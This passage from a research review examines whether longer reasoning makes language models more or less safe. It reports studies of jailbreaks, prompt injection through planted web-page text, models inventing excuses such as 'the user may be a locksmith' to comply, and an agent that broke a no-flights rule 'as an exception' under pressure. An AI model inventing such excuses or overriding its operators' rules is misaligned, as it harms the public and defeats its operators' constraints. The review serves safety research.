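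Two other results suggest that some of the gain doesn't depend on the model reasoning when it answers. Before the model wrote a trace, its internal representations of attack prompts and ambiguous harmless prompts were already further apart than the control model's. One attack also often disrupted the format, so that the model never closed its reasoning section. The model still resisted 84% of those attempts, compared with 93% when it did close the section. Practice at reasoning during training may have taught the model to recognise harmful requests sooner, which would be a form of early commitment.

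### Seeing through trick questions

More recently, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tried to improve inference by training three open reasoning models on 72,000 trick questions. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where the answer is to drive because the car needs to be there. Under 1% of the questions were in a safety-related category, yet harmful compliance fell in eight of nine comparisons, by an average of 9 percentage points across all nine.

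Over-refusal also fell slightly. Out of 250 harmless prompts, one model went from refusing 12 to refusing 11, and the other two each went from 10 to 5. With one training run per model, differences this small could be noise, but there is no sign that the models became safer by refusing more.

When safety training followed the trick questions, harmful compliance was 12 points lower on average than with safety training alone, but over-refusal was 0.8 to 2 points higher. Wang and colleagues had another model examine the traces to see which step had improved. The models reconstructed the requested action and its target about as often as before, with changes between −1.9 and +1.1 points. But the share of traces in which a safety rule determined the response before any harmful planning rose by 14 to 16 points.

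The simplest version of intent inference doesn't easily explain this result. The trick questions should have taught the models to see past misleading wording, but the models' understanding of the requests barely changed. Instead, they got better at acting on that understanding. They may have already understood most of the disguised requests and needed practice at letting that understanding override the instruction they were given.

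### Intent and risk across models

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests. GPT-4o divided each reasoning trace into passages and labelled them, for example as inferring the user's intent or redirecting the request to something safe. A trace counted as aware of intent if the inference came before any redirection.

Models with more intent-aware traces gave much less risky answers, with a rank correlation of about −0.95. But the models also differed in size and safety training, and either could improve both measures. The intent-aware label also depends partly on the order of passages, so a trace that redirects the request before discussing its purpose would not count as aware. And since every request was harmful, the correlation doesn't show whether the models inferred intent well or were just suspicious in general.

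Differences between topics are more informative about the chain of thought. In cybersecurity and privacy, models often recognised the harmful intent and still gave some of the most actionable answers. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards helpfulness, especially with code and technical instructions. More reasoning about the user's purpose would not help much if the model had already recognised it and complied anyway.

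### When the inferred purpose is wrong

A model can also infer a harmless purpose for a harmful request. Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability that the shed request is harmful. The user has added two false clues, a claim to be a locksmith and an invented work order, and the model treats each as five times as likely to come from a harmless user as from a harmful one. The probability drops to 64% after the first clue and 26% after the second. With the same 50% threshold, the model refuses after a short trace that stops at the first clue, but complies after a longer trace that considers both.

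Something similar may happen in Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen model in SafeRBench. According to Gao and colleagues, its reasoning often recast malicious aims as reasonable assumptions. Awareness of intent appeared in 71% of its traces, compared with 93% for the much smaller Qwen3-30B. Turning reasoning on made the answers of mid-sized Qwen models less risky but those of Qwen3-235B riskier. That comparison tests whether a model reasons at all, so it doesn't show the effect of a longer trace.

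Intent inference therefore doesn't predict whether longer reasoning makes a model safer or less safe. This is a weakness, because an explanation that fits both outcomes is hard to refute. To make it testable, we have to look at which purpose the model infers. Longer reasoning should make answers safer when it leads the model to the user's true purpose, and less safe when it wrongly leads it to a harmless one. Replacing the purpose stated in a trace, while keeping the trace the same length, should then change the answer. If it doesn't, the inferred purpose probably doesn't drive the decision.

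Even then, researchers would need to know where a false purpose came from. If a trace describes the user as a locksmith, the model may have believed a claim in the prompt, or it may have invented the detail as an excuse to comply, which would be loophole search. The two traces could look identical, so researchers would have to check the prompt to see whether the user claimed to be a locksmith.

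## More reasoning finds gaps in the safety rules

Under the loophole-search explanation, longer reasoning gives a model more chances to get around its rules, but "loophole" can mean two things. The model can make up a reason to comply, for example by deciding that someone who wants to open a neighbour's shed is probably a locksmith. An outsider can also find a request that the rules don't clearly forbid, which the model may answer without making a mistake. Longer reasoning gives the model more room to make up an excuse, but gaps in the rules exist before it starts to reason.

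### Excuses that models make up

An invented excuse is easiest to recognise when the user has given no reason for asking. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open reasoning models on StrongReject, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests. Developers had made these models, which had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, by training existing models further in reasoning, mostly on mathematics, science and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning versions gave them to 60% to 95%. An answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail.

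Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user could be a security professional testing the shop's defences. In other traces, models treated a request as hypothetical or fictional, imagined benefits of helping, or speculated about legal exceptions. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They used GPT-5 to find sentences containing such excuses, after checking its labels against nearly 8,300 sentences they had labelled by hand. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one excuse.

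The models generally recognised that the requests were harmful. In more than 85% of the traces that contained an excuse, the model also called the request harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, they classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. Inferring the user's purpose more accurately would therefore have made little difference. The models don't seem to have copied the excuses from their reasoning training. The s1.1 models learned from only 1,000 science problems and puzzles, in which Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

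### Whether the excuse changes the answer

A model could write an excuse even when it would have complied without one, so finding excuses in traces doesn't show that they cause compliance. Yong and Bach measured the effect of excuses on the hidden states of s1.1-7B. They identified one direction that tracks the model's inclination to comply and another that tracks the perceived harmfulness of the request. Across 102 hand-labelled cases, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harmfulness score by 2.9. They then had the model rewrite each excuse until the sentence no longer contained one, keeping all the earlier text the same. The replacements barely changed either score (−0.2 for compliance and 0.1 for perceived harmfulness).

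Some excuses lowered perceived harmfulness more than others. Assuming the user meant no harm lowered it by 4.1, while speculating about legal exceptions lowered it by 1.9.

This is good evidence that an excuse changes the hidden state, but weaker evidence that it changes the answer. The perceived-harmfulness score may fall partly because a sentence about a student or a security professional describes something harmless. Researchers could measure the effect on the answer directly by sampling many complete answers from just before and just after each excuse, as Ri and colleagues did for other turning points in a trace.

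Yong and Bach also tried to undo the effect by pushing the hidden state back towards higher perceived harmfulness right after an excuse. Without the push, s1.1-7B went on to outline how to carry out the request about 90% of the time. Stronger pushes produced more refusals, so perceived harmfulness can still influence the answer at that point. But a strong enough push might cause a refusal even in a trace without an excuse, so this doesn't prove that the excuse caused the compliance.

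Another of their measurements fits the early-commitment explanation. At the last token of the prompt, before s1.1-7B had written anything, its compliance score on these requests was strongly positive, while the score of the model it was trained from was strongly negative. Reasoning training had made the model more likely to comply from the start, so an excuse may only remove the last obstacle to a decision that was already likely.

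Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning length at 500 tokens in their safety tests, so the results can't show whether longer traces contain more excuses or lead to more compliance.

### Excuses that no longer work

A small amount of safety training restored most of the refusals. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original model, adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 science problems and puzzles. Harmful compliance on StrongReject fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did as well as before on science and mathematics tests. For a model based on Llama, the same method reduced harmful compliance from 81.7% to 8.1%. The protection was weaker on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, where the rate for s1.1-7B fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. These rates cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the models also began refusing harmless ones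 more often.

About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still followed a trace that contained an excuse, so the model could make an excuse and refuse anyway. Yong and Bach attribute this to a lower general tendency to comply, which they also found in the hidden states. Counting excuses is a poor way to test loophole search, because a longer trace could contain twice as many without making the model less safe, provided the model doesn't act on them.

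### Failures without an excuse

Many unsafe answers don't seem to depend on an excuse. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning models' responses to 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the model recognised the harm but complied anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

When Mao and colleagues sorted these cases, they found that models recast the request as harmless in only 37% to 41% of them, depending on the model. In 57% to 59%, the model treated a warning as enough to make the answer acceptable, and the rest involved faulty logic. For DeepSeek-R1, recasting the request accounts for about 38% of all unsafe answers (93.7% × 40.9%).

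The warnings may or may not count as loopholes. A model has found a loophole if its reasoning concludes that the rules allow a dangerous answer as long as it comes with a disclaimer. But a model that would have answered anyway and routinely adds disclaimers could produce the same text without having found one.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, makes finer distinctions. It collects 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces from four open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each of the 56,931 sentences, using human-labelled examples as a guide. The labels separate excusing the user, such as assuming that a burglar is a locksmith, from recasting the task, such as calling burglary instructions educational. Excuses for the user averaged 0.77 sentences per trace (1.37% of all sentences), and recasting the task averaged 0.65 (1.16%). The percentages are low mainly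 because so many of the sentences are about the harmful content itself.

The sentences just before the harmful content are more informative. In 70% of the traces that reached such content, Kakkar and colleagues found neither an excuse nor any safety language in the five sentences before it. That counts against loophole search as the main cause of these failures, though not decisively. Checking five sentences misses any earlier excuse, and a trace that turns harmful in its second sentence has only one sentence to check. The four models also had incomplete safety training, so they may often have complied without needing an excuse.

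Kakkar and colleagues sampled only traces that turned out at least partly harmful, so their data can't show whether excuses are rarer in traces that end in refusal. Results from the retrained s1.1-7B suggest that excuses may be common in those traces too.

### Requests that the rules don't clearly forbid

Sometimes the gap is in the safety rules rather than in the model's reasoning. The main evidence comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI asked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, for different amounts of reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded.

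Some of the tests had exact rules, so it was easy to check whether an attack succeeded. In one, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked block of text that the model was told to ignore. An attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42. In another, the model looked for an answer on a web page where an attacker had planted instructions. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack success rate on the arithmetic problems tended to zero as the model reasoned more. On the web pages, it fell to zero in most settings.

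In some of the arithmetic tests, attack success rose and then fell as the model reasoned more. The attacker might want seven times the correct answer, and Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed a certain amount of reasoning to work that out. The early rise would then reflect the model's ability to do what the attacker wanted, rather than its discovery of a loophole.

Other tests used harmful requests from StrongReject, for which the model had to rely on policies it had learned in training. People often struggled to agree on whether an answer violated them. More reasoning helped against a fixed set of known jailbreaks. But an automated attacker that could keep trying new versions of a request succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned.

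Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies rather than a failure of the model. The grader compared the answer with the original harmful request, but the model saw only the attacker's version, which might no longer have a harmful aim. The policies could require the model to answer that version. For instance, a general explanation of how shed locks work could help a burglar, but a model whose policy permits such explanations has no reason to refuse. OpenAI's web summary of the study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), describes some of the requested information as "not prohibited in all circumstances".

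Zaremba and colleagues compare the safety rules to a law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a clear law but can't fill a gap in the law. If they are right about the grader, these results leave little support for the idea that the models' own reasoning led them to comply. Even taken at face value, the results show only that attacks kept succeeding as reasoning increased, not that they succeeded more often.

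Zaremba and colleagues did find, however, that at every requested effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. They suggest that the models got stuck in unproductive loops. A search for excuses to comply could produce a similar pattern. But the models chose how long to reason at each effort level, so a difficult attack could have caused both the extra reasoning and the failure.

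### Attacks by people

In a further test by Zaremba and colleagues, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced. Expert human judges assessed the results, which avoids the problem with the automated grader. The attackers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

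| Reasoning effort | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, so more reasoning can help even when the policies leave room for interpretation. However, each average is based on only 20 successes, so the small differences between the middle three levels mean little.

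The success rates in the second row may overstate the benefit. The test at the lowest level used 80 prompts that had worked at higher levels, while the test at the highest level used 80 that had worked at lower ones. If prompts must be stronger to succeed at higher levels, the test was harder at the lowest level.

Those success rates also stop falling at about 20%. If the judges applied the policies correctly, the remaining successes are real violations that further reasoning did not prevent. The cause could be excuses in the trace, drift, or an early decision to comply, and we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

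### How one mechanism can raise or lower compliance

A simple illustrative model shows why loophole search doesn't imply that longer reasoning is always worse. Suppose each sentence of a reasoning trace has probability *p* of settling the trace on compliance, because the language model finds an excuse and acts on it, and probability *q* of settling it on refusal, because the language model finds a decisive reason not to help. Once settled, a trace never changes course. If it is still unsettled at the end, it leads to compliance half the time.

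After *n* sentences, the share of unsettled traces is *u* = (1 − *p* − *q*)^*n*. Of the settled traces, a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) complies. The compliance rate is therefore

(1 − *u*) × *p*/(*p* + *q*) + *u*/2.

With *p* = 0.002 and *q* = 0.006, compliance falls from about 42% at 50 sentences to 25% at 500. If we swap the two probabilities, it rises from 58% to 75%. If they are equal, it stays at 50% at every length. The model finds loopholes in all three cases, but compliance rises with length only when the model settles on an excuse more often than on a reason to refuse.

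A length curve alone therefore isn't enough to identify the cause. A model that gets better at inferring the user's true purpose could produce the same fall from 42% to 25%, and drift could produce the same rise from 58% to 75%.

Here too, a model can write an excuse without acting on it. The 50 safety examples seem to have lowered *p* for s1.1-7B, although excuses remained common in its traces. Unlike the simplified model described here, real models can reverse a decision, and their chance of finding an excuse probably changes as the trace goes on.

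### What an exact rule should change

Loophole search makes a more distinctive prediction about the rules themselves. If longer reasoning makes a model less safe because the model finds gaps in a rule, then making the rule exact should remove the harmful length slope. A researcher could give the model one of two rules about the shed:

- **Vague:** "Don't help people open locks unless they have a good reason."
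- **Exact:** "Don't explain how to open a lock without its key, whoever is asking and whatever the reason."

The model can comply under the vague rule as soon as it imagines that the user is a locksmith, but imagining this makes no difference under the exact rule. In the illustration, switching to the exact rule sets *p* to zero and leaves *q* unchanged.

| *p* and *q* under the vague rule | Vague rule, from 50 to 500 sentences | Exact rule, from 50 to 500 sentences |
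|---|---|---|
| 0.002 and 0.006 | 42% to 25% | 37% to 2% |
| 0.004 and 0.004 | 50% to 50% | 41% to 7% |
| 0.006 and 0.002 | 58% to 75% | 45% to 18% |

The exact rule lowers compliance at both lengths, but a stricter rule would do that under almost any explanation, and it would also make the model refuse an owner who has lost the key. The evidence for loophole search would be that compliance in the bottom row no longer rises with length. If drift caused the rise, it could persist under the exact rule, because a model can lose track of an exact rule in a long trace too.

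OpenAI's results look like the middle row. With more reasoning, attack success fell toward zero where the rules were exact but stayed roughly flat for ambiguous requests. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in open models, where longer reasoning helped when the prompt stated what to ignore but changed almost nothing on plain harmful requests.

However, neither study gave a model both an exact and a vague rule for the same request. In the tests by Zaremba and colleagues, many of the exact rules were in the prompt, while the safety policies came from training, so the models may have benefited from having the rule in the prompt rather than from its exactness. Ignoring a marked block of text is also a very different task from judging a harmful request. Finally, longer reasoning did not make the models less safe on the ambiguous requests, so there was no decline in safety that an exact rule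 could have prevented.

A model can also break a rule that has no gap in it. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using outside software. In one scenario, a rule banned air travel, but the user urgently needed to be in Tokyo by 09:00 and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After finding no permitted way to arrive on time, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". It put the user's goal ahead of the rule rather than reinterpreting the rule.

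This kind of pressure lowered the share of constraints that GPT-4o satisfied from 71% to 55%. Stating the rules prominently and repeatedly didn't help GPT-4o, which satisfied 51% under high pressure, but it raised Qwen3-32B's share from 33% to 41%. When the models had to check their plans for violations before acting, the drop caused by pressure grew from 16.6 to 18.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and shrank from 13.0 to 12.2 for Qwen3-32B. Jiang and Tang take the GPT-4o result as confirmation that reasoning can speed up violations, but the changes are small and go in opposite directions. The experiment also didn't vary trace length, so it doesn't show how longer reasoning would affect an agent with an exact rule.

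A direct test would start with a model that becomes less safe when forced to produce longer reasoning traces under the vague rule, then replace that rule with the exact one. The exact rule would have to state that it takes priority over the user's goal, or the model could still make an exception for an urgent case. The requests should contain no false claims about the user, because an exact rule would stop the model from acting on those as well as on its own excuses. If the requests did contain false claims, a change in how safety varies with trace length would not show which of the two had made the model less safe.

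## Long reasoning leaves the conditions of safety training

Developers teach a model to refuse using examples that cover only some of the situations it will meet. According to the drift explanation, a long reasoning trace takes the model outside the situations those examples cover, so its safety training has less control over what it does. Unlike loophole search, drift doesn't require the model to find an excuse to comply, because the reason to refuse may stop affecting its reasoning.

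This explanation has three versions. In the absolute-length version, the trace is longer than any in the safety training, so the model has never learned how to behave that far into a trace. In the dilution version, the harmful request makes up less and less of the text the model attends to, so it influences the answer less. In the third version, the model may return to behavior from before its safety training, such as solving whatever problem it is given.

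All three concern unusual traces rather than unusual requests. Suppose a model's safety training contained only English requests and traces of up to 1,000 tokens. A Welsh request for burglary advice is unusual even if the model reasons for only 200 tokens, and more reasoning may help because the model can translate the request into English. If the request is in English but the model reasons for 20,000 tokens, only the trace is unusual, and this is where drift predicts safety failures.

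### How a request loses its share of attention

As a language model writes each token, it draws on the earlier tokens and gives each one a weight. The weights add up to 1, so the request and the trace compete for them. If the request has *n* tokens, the trace has *L*, and each request token gets *w* times the weight of a trace token, the request's share is

*wn* / (*wn* + *L*).

For a 100-token request with *w* = 1, the share falls from 20% after 400 tokens of reasoning to 1% after 9,900. With *w* = 25, the share after 9,900 tokens is 20%. A model that learns to keep attending to the request can therefore offset much of the dilution. Restating the request throughout the trace should also reduce the dilution.

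The clearest measurements of dilution come from safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them on texts of 256 to 32,768 words. One set of texts surrounded an unsafe passage with harmless text from Wikipedia. The other repeated the unsafe passage to reach the same length, so the text grew longer without diluting the passage.

| How the text grew | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words |
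|---|---|---|
| Harmless text added | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Unsafe passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Detection fell on average by 51 percentage points when harmless text was added and by 18 when the passage was repeated, so dilution seems to cause most of the loss. The comparison is inexact because repetition also gives a classifier more chances to notice the passage, which could hide part of the effect of length. Results also varied widely between classifiers. With harmless text added, one classifier's detection rate fell from 86% to almost zero, while another's fell only from 84% to 69%.

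Chen and colleagues then measured attention in six of the classifiers. As the text grew 128 times longer, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Deleting everything except the unsafe passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24%, so shortening the text alone did not help.

They also directly increased attention to the passage in a small set of the components that distribute attention weights. An eightfold increase raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen components did not help. So attention affects the decision, but the gain is small compared with a 51-point loss.

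These classifiers were given long inputs rather than reasoning they had generated themselves. Most of a reasoning model's trace usually concerns the request, unlike an unrelated encyclopaedia article, so the same number of tokens could cause much less dilution in a trace.

### Dilution inside a trace

Two papers report some evidence of a similar effect in reasoning models. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that an internal refusal signal in Qwen3-14B weakened as the reasoning trace grew longer. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Wu and colleagues of earlier sections) found that attention to the original input also fell as the trace grew.

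The effect on refusals was less uniform. With reasoning on, three models refused 99.6% to 99.8% of plain harmful requests. But Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell on three kinds of jailbreak, from 92% to 57% on one, from 86% to 73% on another and from 46% to 40% on the third. If dilution were enough to undermine a refusal, the models should have refused fewer plain requests too. However, the researchers set a limit of 4,096 tokens and did not force the models to use them all, so the models may have refused the plain requests after a short trace.

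If dilution caused the losses, repeating the input after the trace should reverse them. When Wu, Xiong and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, the model recovered 7 of the 35 points lost on the first jailbreak, less than 1 of the 12.5 lost on the second, and slightly more than the 6 lost on the last. The repeated input included the jailbreak, which may have worked a second time, so the small recoveries on the first two don't rule out dilution.

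The content of a trace may matter more than its length. *RAPO* treats a trace as a series of ideas, some of which come with a safety judgement, such as "harmful" for making a bomb. The model then uses these judgements as examples when it decides about the original request. On this view, a long trace leaves the model with few examples only when it rarely mentions safety.

Text from outside the model can have a similar effect. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in on a picture. On average, the tools increased the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse by 5.7 percentage points. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. Reverse causation could partly explain this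 link, because a model that is already going to refuse has no need to zoom in.

Takehi and colleagues inserted the original request and image again just before the answer, which reduced the failure rate by 7.6% on average. This is better evidence because the researchers controlled the change. They also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged. The failure rate was 34.2% with the fake tool and 34.0% with the real one, so new information from the tool does not seem to cause the failures.

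That last result doesn't fit the dilution explanation well, however. In these tests the image often contains the harmful part of the request, and the fake tool gave the model another full copy of the image. If dilution of the image were the main problem, the fake tool should have caused fewer failures. Using tools at all, or the length of the exchange, may matter more.

### Why refusals can rise as well as fall

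*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding in the input. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less often as the padding grew. The abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's final rate as about 10%, but the results section describes it as half the starting rate. GPT-5 kept refusing most tasks at every length.

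The effect of padding on refusals can even change direction within one model. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as the input approached the model's maximum length.

A lower refusal rate did not always mean more harm, because the models were also becoming less capable. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could not complete even the harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them had fallen from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model might refuse any request, even a harmless one, if it can't interpret the input.

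GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast both lost performance faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. A reasoning trace always comes after the request, so it is in the less favourable position. However, unlike a reasoning trace, the padding was supplied in the input rather than written by the model.

The absolute-length version of drift predicts this kind of unstable behaviour. Safety training rewards refusals at the lengths it covers but doesn't directly constrain behaviour at longer lengths. Two models could therefore behave identically up to 4,000 tokens and very differently at 40,000. One might stop recognising the cue it learned to refuse on, while the other might treat any confusing text as suspicious.

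The dilution explanation predicts more specifically that the model will miss more harmful requests as the harmful part fades, without flagging more harmless ones. The classifiers in *LongGuard* fit this pattern, because their accuracy on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points on average.

The absolute-length explanation, like intent inference, allows safety to change in either direction, so a better test is the length at which the change begins. If a model's safety training included reasoning only up to 4,000 tokens long, its behaviour should become less reliable somewhere beyond that length, and extending the training to 16,000 tokens should make the decline begin later.

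### Returning to earlier habits

Training in reasoning can give a model habits that compete with refusal. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained three models on the same mathematics problems and solutions, both with and without long reasoning traces. Training with the traces made the models much more likely to fulfil harmful requests, while training without them weakened safety far less. The paper suggests that the traces teach a habit of trying one approach after another until something works.

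A longer trace would give this habit more time to take over. But a persistent model might also be more likely to look for an excuse, and the paper describes models reasoning their way into harmful answers. The result therefore fits loophole search about as well as drift.

Small changes in a model's output probabilities can also add up over a long trace. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence for a whole trace is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so 0.01 per token would add up to 1 after 100 tokens and 40 after 4,000. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) used KL divergence to compare 1.5-billion-parameter models with their earlier versions, and found that reasoning training had moved them much further than ordinary instruction training had.

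A model can therefore write traces very different from its earlier version's even if each word choice has barely changed. The new traces aren't necessarily less safe, because two traces can differ in almost every sentence and both end in refusal.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones, then compared each trained model with its original version. Both the next-word probabilities and the hidden states were closer to the original model's for unsafe answers than for safe ones. When they sampled eight answers and chose the one whose hidden state least resembled the original's, attack success fell by 28% to 35% across three sets of tests, while choosing at random made little difference.

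We would expect this result if unsafe answers come from old habits, but also if the measure simply detected refusals, since the new training taught the model to refuse after careful reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang also did not compare the results with trace length. Drift would require the model to move back towards its original version as the trace grows, which they could check by measuring the similarity at several points in each trace.

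A model's earlier habits can also be better than its recent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses "drift" to mean a change caused by further training, not by long reasoning. The paper further trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on data with different shares of harmful examples. Without reasoning, a version trained on 75% harmful examples scored 21 percentage points worse on self-interest than one trained on no harmful examples. The gap shrank to 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning and was about 4 points with 4,096.

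The harmful training came last here, so reasoning may have brought back better habits from before it. Part of the gap also closed because reasoning pushed every version towards the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. Runs that reached the token limit looked somewhat more affected by the harmful training than runs that finished naturally, which hints at the opposite effect. However, the paper calls this comparison exploratory, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

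### Safety training at longer lengths

If long traces are a problem because safety training didn't cover them, training on long traces should help. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this with L1 models, which are trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. They safety-trained versions with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each training prompt specified a random length of up to 4,000 tokens, and the reward combined a safety score with a penalty for missing that length.

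Balaji and colleagues then tested the models on 60 jailbreak prompts at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, all within the range that the training covered. Safety was better than before the training, and it still improved as the traces got longer. They don't discuss whether safety depended less on length than it had before the training.

Drift predicts that training at long lengths removes a decline in safety, not an improvement, so this result doesn't contradict it. But drift can't explain the improvement, so longer reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by revealing more about the user's intent. The test was also small (a safe rate of 40% on 60 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points) and did not measure over-refusal.

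The missing comparison requires a second set of models, trained on the same safety examples but with only short traces. If those models became less safe at 3,600 tokens and the models trained on traces of up to 4,000 tokens did not, the range of trace lengths in training would be the likely reason.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar parts

Research on attacked images suggests that extra reasoning can still help outside the training conditions. Attackers can change an image's pixels slightly so that a model misreads it. When Zaremba and colleagues tried more reasoning against such images, the attack success rate on one OpenAI model fell only from 46% to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If a model can still make out the object in an image, it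 can follow an instruction about that object, even if the whole image is unlike anything it has seen.

One experiment compared three related models that had received no training on attacked images, a little, or a lot. The researchers repeated a defensive instruction up to five times in the prompt and counted how many rounds of pixel changes an attack needed to succeed. With large changes allowed, five repetitions raised the average from 25 rounds to 63 for the model with the most training, but only from 6 to 7 for the model with none. The model with a little training gained more when the changes were smaller, and so closer to what it had seen in training. Its average then rose from 19 rounds to 27.

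Repeating an instruction isn't reasoning, so McDonald and colleagues also tested models that wrote out their reasoning before naming the object in an attacked image. Accuracy rose from 62% to 73% for the model with the most training on attacks and from 38% to 44.5% for the model with none. They count only the first gain as statistically significant, but with just 200 images, the difference between the gains is too small to show that one model benefited more.

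The result was clearer in a separate model trained to reason. Forcing it to reason for thousands of tokens made it significantly more robust to attacks only if the researchers had first trained its image-processing component to withstand them. The ICLR 2026 conference version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* therefore recommends combining this training with extra reasoning.

This argument and drift could both be right, because the argument is about unusual inputs and drift is about unusual traces. The first 2,000 tokens of reasoning could help a model understand a request in Welsh, and further reasoning could then take the model beyond the trace lengths at which it learned to refuse. But if a model can handle anything made of familiar parts, a long trace may not be a problem either, since a 16,000-token trace might consist of 80 short steps, each much like those in the safety training. The image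 experiments measured whether models recognised objects and followed instructions, so they don't test whether models refuse harmful requests after a long trace.

### Replacing the reasoning with harmless text

If drift makes models less safe as their traces get longer, two results should follow that loophole search and intent inference don't predict. First, safety training at those lengths should reduce the decline, even if the rules and the information about the user stay the same. Second, harmless text of the same length should reproduce the decline, even though it contains no excuses and no new guesses about what the user wants.

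A further test would repeat the harmful request at regular intervals in the harmless text, so that its share of the text stops shrinking as the text grows. The three versions of drift then give different predictions about a model that becomes less safe with length:

| Change | Absolute length | Dilution | Earlier habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training on long traces | Decline disappears | Decline shrinks if the model learns to keep attending to the request | Decline shrinks if the training reaches the late parts of the trace |
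| Harmless text instead of reasoning | Decline remains | Decline remains | Decline remains only if the text brings back old habits |
| Request repeated throughout that text | Decline remains | Decline mostly disappears | Little further change |

For the shed example, a researcher could follow the request with 200, 2,000 or 20,000 tokens about gardening and then have the model answer. If compliance rises as much as it does after the same number of tokens of the model's reasoning about the shed, excuses can't be the main cause. If compliance rises only when the model writes its own reasoning, drift through length or dilution is unlikely.

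The gardening text is off-policy, though, and a model might behave oddly just because its trace suddenly changes subject. Comparing 200 tokens of the text with 20,000 helps separate this effect from the effect of length, because both contain the change of subject. Harmless text could also change the answer by giving the model more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. Safety training at different trace lengths can help separate these possibilities, because if drift is the cause, the decline should start later when the training covers longer traces.

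## Extra computation or what the reasoning says

The compute account predicts that harmless text in place of a reasoning trace could change a model's answer, because the model does more calculation before answering. Under content accounts such as intent inference and loophole search, the trace has to bring up something that affects the answer, for example that the shed belongs to a neighbour.

A reasoning trace of 4,000 tokens usually involves more computation and more content than one of 400. Researchers can separate the two by padding a trace with meaningless tokens, or by shortening it while keeping its content.

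### How a meaningless token can help

A language model passes every token through a fixed number of layers. At each layer, the model can combine what it has calculated for the current token with what it has calculated for earlier ones. A dot placed after a question contains no information about the question, but the model can still work on the question at the dot's position and use the result at later positions.

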